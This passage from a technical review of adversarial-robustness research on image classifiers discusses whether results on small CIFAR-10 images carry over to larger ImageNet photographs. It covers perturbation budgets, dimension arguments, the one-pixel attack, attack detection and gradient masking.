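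Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a definition that makes the gap precise. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to picture $x$ after which people name a different class. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest picture of another class in the dataset. Changing $x$ into that picture is one way to make people name another class, so

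$$\varepsilon^*(x) \le d(x).$$

Yang's team measured $d(x)$, which is only an upper limit on $\varepsilon^*(x)$. Proving that attacks at 8/255 preserve the class would require a lower limit, which distances within the dataset cannot provide. The definition of $\varepsilon^*(x)$ also leaves out ambiguous images, which people no longer recognise but don't see as another class either.

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that the separation between classes depends little on image content. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label was 0.098, still more than three times the usual budget. The average was 0.475, almost the same as the 0.479 for the real labels. The smallest distances shrank, as one would expect if similar images usually share a class. But the randomly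 labelled classes were still far enough apart to satisfy the theorem, largely because any two photographs are likely to differ a lot in at least one of 3,072 values.

Yang and colleagues write that their measurements show only that close pairs are too rare to appear in these datasets, and do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the wider population of pictures. They mainly aimed to argue that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, and separation is more relevant to that question.

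MNIST is a counterexample. The smallest distance between training digits of different classes is 0.737, so by the reasoning above, any change of up to about 0.37 should leave a digit's class unchanged. Tramèr's team altered 100 test digits by at most 0.3 to look like other digits, and counted a success when more than 70% of the people who looked at a digit agreed on a new label. An automatic method succeeded on 21% of the digits and changes by hand on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, slightly above 0.37, the changes by hand succeeded on 88%.

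These limits are about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and digits are easy to change into other digits, so the percentages don't carry over to CIFAR-10. The experiment does show that separation between classes doesn't guarantee that an attacked image still shows its labelled class. People still have to judge how many attacked CIFAR-10 images have lost theirs.

### When keeping the label is the mistake

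The altered digits also exposed a failure that counts as a success in robust accuracy. Tramèr's team tested a defence that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the official label for 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the digits altered by hand within that limit, its output matched people's labels only 12% of the time. It still output "3" after the picture had become a 5, as the guarantee required. Models that were more robust by the usual measure gave labels that differed from people's more often on these digits.

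Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced the same kind of failure on CIFAR-10 by making large, visible changes to images while preserving the classifier's original, correct answer. An independent automatic recogniser identified only about 49% of the changed images, while the classifier still gave all of them their original label. A pilot with five people also found this gap. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. Borji's changes were larger than RobustBench allows, so they do not show how often this happens within the 8/255 limit.

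An attack may also have made some of the 7,371 images that the network got right look like another class, while the network still gave the official label. The CIFAR-10 study would have missed these because Bartoldson's raters saw only images that the network got wrong. The benchmark would count them as successes, although people would call the network's answer wrong. If there are many of them, they inflate the score of 73.71%, while the 727 make it too low. Measuring the net effect would require a study that shows people both the images the network got right and those it got wrong.

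## Whether findings on small images hold on larger ones

A defence that leads on CIFAR-10 may be of little use on ordinary-sized photographs. Attackers have far more pixel values to change in these images, researchers use a different perturbation budget, and the classifier usually must distinguish hundreds of classes instead of ten. Some broad findings about adversarial training have still carried over to ImageNet, mainly that larger networks and more training images help. The evidence that particular methods keep their advantage is much weaker.

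### Comparing budgets across image sizes

On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ImageNet classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels reads 150,528 values, compared with CIFAR-10's 3,072. The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is half as large, 4/255, but the longest permitted change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 6.09.$$

An attacker on ImageNet can change each pixel value by only half as much as one on CIFAR-10, but the total change, measured by Euclidean length, can be 3.5 times as large. At the same average brightness and contrast, a 224×224 image has seven times the Euclidean length of a 32×32 one, so the ImageNet change is half as large relative to the image. Because ImageNet's budget is stricter by two of these measures and looser by the third, robust accuracies on the two datasets aren't directly comparable, even before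 accounting for the number of classes.

### The argument that larger images are easier to attack

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that networks become more vulnerable as images grow, for reasons that have nothing to do with what the images show. They start from the loss gradient $g$, which has one entry for each of the $d$ pixel values. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the change is small enough for the loss to rise in a straight line, the total rise is about

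$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i| = \varepsilon \, d \, \bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average size of one gradient entry. To stay equally robust on larger images, a network would need $\bar g$ to shrink in proportion to $1/d$.

The usual way of setting up a network makes it shrink more slowly. Programmers give each unit random starting weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals neither fade nor explode on their way through the layers. In a single unit connected to every pixel value, a typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the attacker can move its output by roughly

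$$\varepsilon \, d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon \sqrt{d}.$$

In a linear model whose weights are equal in size and have a Euclidean norm of 1, an attacker who can change each input by up to 8/255 can move the output by about 1.7 with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and by about 12 with the 150,528 inputs of a 224×224 color image. Random noise of the same size per input would typically move the output by only 0.03 in both cases, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel, whereas the attacker chooses the sign of each change so that all the effects add up.

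Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same square-root growth holds for deep networks of ordinary and convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Their proof assumes that weights average zero, have the standard starting variance, and are unrelated to one another, and that each ReLU switches off half its inputs. These assumptions fit an untrained network well but don't hold after training. The theorem also excludes residual networks, in which signals can skip layers. It therefore doesn't cover most of the leading CIFAR-10 defences, which use ResNets or WideResNets.

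They therefore also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the total size of the gradient still grew with the square root of the number of input values, as predicted, and the networks became easier to attack.

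Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size. The dependence shrank as the PGD attacks used in training grew larger, and it disappeared at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. For a given loss of accuracy, a network trained on enlarged images could then be as robust as one trained on the originals. The networks behaved as if they first shrank the enlarged images back to 32 pixels.

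These attacks used a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of 1/255. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is nearly forty times larger. A linear approximation is most accurate for the smallest changes, so this experiment is better evidence about why undefended networks are fragile than about scores at 8/255.

### Why size alone doesn't decide it

Two other papers enlarged handwritten digits and reached a different conclusion about resolution. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), linear classifiers learned to tell 3s from 7s at the normal 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200, which is more than 50 times as many pixels. The changes needed to fool them were no less visible on the large digits. The paper argues that an attack's effect on the classifier's output has to be compared with the size of that output, which also grows with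 the image.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) includes a proof that fooling classifiers on digits enlarged by copying pixels is fundamentally no easier or harder than fooling them on the originals. Larger images need not put the defender at a disadvantage, because a classifier for small digits can be used on enlarged ones by first averaging each block of copies. If an attacker changes every pixel by at most ε, each average also changes by at most ε, so the combined classifier is exactly as robust on large digits as the original is on small ones.

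In practice, networks trained on the enlarged digits were more vulnerable, which the same paper attributes to weak training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly hold the classifiers responsible rather than the images. Higher resolution makes it easier for training to produce a fragile network, but a robust one exists at either size. The paper also compares enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 images that have a similar number of values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more susceptible, so image content mattered much more in that comparison than the number of values.

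Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, whereas a better camera would. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, merged into 12 classes, and compared networks trained on the full-size pictures with networks trained on shrunken copies. Vulnerability depended on image size much as before, but with PGD training, the full-size pictures gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness. Real detail seems to help a robust classifier more than the extra pixel values help an attacker. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone moving from CIFAR-10 to larger photographs, although distinguishing 12 merged classes is still much easier than distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000.

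Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, offer a theory that fits both sets of experiments. They distinguish the number of values in a picture from the dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its pictures differ from their close neighbours. Three methods put CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension at 9, 28 and 32, far below the 3,072 values in each picture. Training pictures provide no information about the remaining directions, so training does not determine how the network behaves there. Attackers can exploit those directions with changes that mean nothing to a person.

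Haldar and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks with ordinary training, the change needed to fool the network shrinks as the gap between the two dimensions grows, and approaches zero for ℓ∞ attacks. Copying pixels widens the gap because it adds values without adding information, while a sharper photograph adds both. The proof assumes well-separated clusters of data and a network trained until it converges. It doesn't cover adversarial training, which trains the network on examples from the unused directions.

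Results at intermediate sizes do not fit any of these theories neatly. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varied the input size on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Robustness generally fell as images grew, but it was also poor for very small images under every attack except Carlini and Wagner's. Shrinking an image presumably destroys some of the information the classifier needs.

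Image size can also change which defence looks best. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested 16 trained models at each of several resolutions. On the ResynthDB task, an adversarially trained MobileNet was the most robust at 64 and 128 pixels, and an adversarially trained EfficientNet was the most robust at 256. At 400 pixels, the most robust was a classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, with JPEG compression applied to each picture first. An adversarially trained model came first at every other combination of task and resolution.

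The 400-pixel result is suspect because JPEG compression rounds values, which can hide gradients from PGD, the attack used in the comparison. The change from MobileNet to EfficientNet is harder to dismiss, because both networks had the same kind of defence. The general advice to use adversarial training therefore held across resolutions, but the choice of network changed.

### Changing a single pixel

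Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used an unusual threat model in which the attacker may change only one pixel, to any colour. Their attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It keeps 400 candidate changes, each consisting of a position and three colour values, and combines them at random to produce 400 new ones. A new candidate replaces its predecessor if it fools the classifier better. This repeats up to 100 times.

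Changing one pixel was enough to change the answers of three undefended networks on 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of the original CIFAR-10 test images that they had classified correctly. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16.04% of images against AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The abstract of the one-pixel attack paper gives a higher CIFAR-10 figure, about 68%, but that experiment used a version of the dataset from Kaggle, a competition website, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. It also included pictures that the networks already misclassified. The results on the original test set are therefore the ones to compare with ImageNet.

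Taken at face value, the larger images were harder to attack, the opposite of what the dimension argument predicts. However, an attacker limited to one pixel gets weaker as images grow, while one limited by ℓ∞ gets stronger. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 picture but only one part in 51,529 of the 227-by-227 images given to AlexNet. Changing one pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, whatever the size of the image. That is almost exactly the length of an 8/255 change to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than a third of what the usual 4/255 budget allows on ImageNet.

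The comparison also puts the ImageNet attack at a disadvantage. Su and colleagues kept the same limit on the number of attempts, although the ImageNet images had about 50 times as many pixels to choose from, and they say that a longer search should succeed more often. Search quality made a large difference on the Kaggle pictures, where their method succeeded against one network, VGG16, on 63.5% of images and random guessing on 15.6%. They also attacked only 150 ImageNet pictures, so the 16% represents about 24 successes, with a standard error of three percentage points. The networks and the number of classes differed too.

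The one-pixel attack shows that undefended networks of that period could fail on large photographs as well as small ones when the image had barely changed, but it can't show how much image size matters. It is also weak evidence about robustness to the usual attacks, since *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network can be vulnerable to one kind of attack and not the other.

### Whether attacks on larger images are easier to detect

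The most direct published objection to generalising from CIFAR-10 concerns detection. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* replaces robust accuracy with the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape a detector:

$$\text{undetected success} = \text{share of attacks missed by the detector} \times \text{attack success rate}.$$

If an attack fools the classifier on every image and the detector misses 11% of the altered images, undetected success is 11%.

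The detector applies a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Adversarial changes often leave a distinctive mark in the strengths of these waves. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, learns to tell attacked images from clean ones. One version of the detector uses only the image, and another also uses the values inside the attacked network.

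On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 had an undetected success rate of 0% against the version of the detector that uses only the image. The rate was 53% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and 43% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The detector did little better than chance at identifying those two attacks.

The table shows the same measurement on ImageNet pictures shrunk to three sizes, including AutoAttack at smaller budgets.

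| Attack | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 11% | 4% | 0.7% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 27% | 19% | 17% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 46% | 40% | 41% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 49% | 55% | 47% |
| DeepFool | 53% | 48% | 52% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 48% | 46% | 41% |

As Lorenz and colleagues say, AutoAttack at 8/255 becomes easier to detect as images get larger. They found the same on photographs of celebrities' faces, where undetected success fell from 22% at 32 pixels to 6% at 64 and 0% at 128. A second table gives 23% for the largest faces, apparently because two of its rows were swapped. But 8/255 is twice the usual ImageNet budget. At 4/255 the decline is smaller, and at 1/255 there is no steady decline.

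An attacker facing this detector would therefore choose a smaller budget. On the ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack at 1/255 still fooled the undefended network at least 99.6% of the time, and the detector missed about half of the altered images, so AutoAttack did as well as DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack. Reducing the budget helped much less on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack at 1/255 fooled the network on only 56% of images, and its undetected success rate was at most 15% at every budget. The claim that other attacks beat AutoAttack even at its best budget holds on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, at least for a detector that sees only the image.

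The measure of undetected success also leaves out false alarms. The published scores are consistent with a test on 300 clean and 300 attacked images in which the CIFAR-10 detector for AutoAttack at 8/255 wrongly flagged 23 clean images, or 8%. On ImageNet at the same budget, it flagged 33% to 39% of clean images, depending on their size, which is too many for a photo service to use it. The version that also has access to the network's internals performed far better. At each ImageNet size, it missed at most one in 300 of the attacks at 8/255 and raised very few false alarms. It still caught most attacks at 1/255 but missed about half of the DeepFool attacks.

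The attacked network had no defence, which limits what the comparison between attacks can show about RobustBench. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack stop once they find a small change that works. Against an undefended network, that change is tiny and hard to detect. Adversarial training is designed to make such changes fail, so the same attacks would have to alter the picture more to fool a model on the leaderboard, and a detector might then catch them too. Lorenz and colleagues did not run the detector on attacks against defended networks.

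None of the attacks tried to avoid the detector, so the results show only that such attacks are easy to detect at 8/255 and that how easy depends on image size. They don't show that a defence which ranks well on CIFAR-10 will rank badly on larger images.

### What carried over to ImageNet

Studies that train robust networks on ImageNet are better evidence. Xie and Yuille (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, found that robustness kept improving as they added layers, up to a 638-layer ResNet. Ordinary accuracy stops gaining much from depth long before that point. Madry and colleagues had already found on small images that adversarial training needs larger networks, and their finding transferred well to ImageNet.

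They also found a problem with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch of images. When a network trained on both clean and attacked images, removing the clean ones from training raised its robust accuracy by 18.3 percentage points. Clean and attacked images apparently differ so much in their statistics that one set of averages suits neither well. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe trains only on attacked images, so researchers who copied it to ImageNet would have avoided the problem without knowing about it.

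The effect of architecture has been less predictable. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts, a newer family of convolutional networks. Both normally start by dividing the image into patches. Replacing that step with a few convolutional layers made both noticeably more robust, with even larger gains against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which they had not been trained on. The largest ConvNeXt reached 57.7% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 77.0% clean accuracy.

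Experiments on CIFAR-10 could hardly have led to this improvement. A standard vision transformer uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which would divide a CIFAR-10 image into only four pieces. Wu and colleagues used 2-by-2 patches for their record CIFAR-10 transformer, so designing their network's first step was a different problem. Vision transformers can do well on both datasets, but the details that make them robust depend on image size.

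Extra data also helped on larger images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Zeyu Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on about a billion web images. It reached about 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, about 11 points above the previous record. The CIFAR-10 records also depended on extra images, though the later ones used mostly synthetic images.

The similarity between the resulting 71% and the 73.71% of Bartoldson's network on CIFAR-10 means little. The ImageNet model's task is harder because it has to choose among 1,000 classes, but easier because each pixel value may change only half as much. The model also trained on far more real photographs.

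These studies used different networks, data and training times, so they can confirm general lessons but not the order of the methods on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. To test that order, researchers would have to train the same methods on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with comparable effort and compare the rankings. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a comparison that takes a day on CIFAR-10 could take weeks on ImageNet, even with the same number of images.

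### A gain that shrank beyond CIFAR-10

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers trained by trial and error with ordinarily trained ones on both small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and larger ones (ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels). In trial-and-error training, the network picks a class for each training image and receives a reward if it is right. Half the time it picks at random, to keep it exploring.

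Most of the experiments used a six-layer convolutional network. The first two result columns in the table show its accuracy under a 250-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0. The last two show the accuracy of versions that also had adversarial training, under the second of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Dataset | Ordinary, PGD | Reinforcement, PGD | Ordinary with adversarial training, AutoAttack | Reinforcement with adversarial training, AutoAttack |
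|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 21.77% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.53% | 13.06% | 15.91% | 17.31% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.72% | 18.04% | 9.34% | 10.72% |

Under PGD, reinforcement learning alone appears to add 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 11 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on ImageNet-100. The attack wasn't harsher on the larger ImageNet-100 images, since a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 7.0, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by fewer than 5 steps out of 255 there, compared with about 32 on CIFAR-10.

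Most of the 51-point gap did not reflect real robustness, however. When Zou and colleagues ran AutoAttack's first attack on CIFAR-10, the two networks scored 15.42% and 16.71%. They were also only about two points apart under an ordinary ℓ∞ PGD attack at 8/255. Images altered using the ordinary network
 reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, compared with 48.84% when it was attacked directly. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign of masked gradients. Zou and colleagues agree, concluding that reinforcement learning makes the damaging changes harder to find without removing them.

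The paper's undefended ResNet-18 gives another reason to distrust the PGD figures. After ordinary training, it kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 14 times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and adding adversarial training lowered this to 28%. The paper attributes the 46% to the smoothness of residual networks. It seems more likely that the attack failed, since it would be very strange for adversarial training to make a network less robust.

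Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is a more serious candidate, because its advantage on CIFAR-10 held up under AutoAttack. That advantage fell from 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.4 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and on ImageNet-100 it came with a 12-point loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the combination did about a point worse than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack's first attack.

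Image size can't be the main cause, because CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10's. The two datasets differ in the number of classes, and therefore in the number of training images per class, which is 5,000 in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100. Zou and colleagues suggest that a small network has too little capacity for the harder task, and that adversarial training may need different settings on each dataset. Training time may also have contributed, since the reinforcement-trained networks ran for 2,000 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 100.

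A quick run on CIFAR-100 would have corrected the expectation, based on CIFAR-10 results alone, of a large benefit on photographs. Such a run would not reveal problems that appear only at high resolution, but it checks whether a gain depends on having ten classes and takes less compute than a run on larger images.

### Shifted data at the same size

CIFAR-10 scores predict robustness better when the new images are also small. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 706 robust models on 23 kinds of shifted data, such as new photographs and noisy or blurred images, and against 6 kinds of attack not used in their training. Robust accuracy on the shifted images generally rose with robust accuracy on the standard test images, in a nearly linear relationship.

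This extends what Croce and colleagues found on a smaller collection of models, and it supports using the standard test to choose between methods whose scores differ clearly. However, accuracy under attack fell severely on shifted data, and the researchers predicted from the linear trend that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robustness there, however well they did on the standard images.

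The benchmark tests CIFAR-10 models on shifted sets, including CIFAR-10.1, that still consist of 32-by-32 pictures of the same ten classes. It tests ImageNet models separately, on shifted versions of ImageNet. A strong correlation within each dataset doesn't establish one between them, because the CIFAR-10 models are never tested on large photographs. Applying a method to larger images requires training a new model, with a new budget and often a new architecture, and the method's advantage can disappear at that stage, as it nearly did for reinforcement learning with adversarial training.
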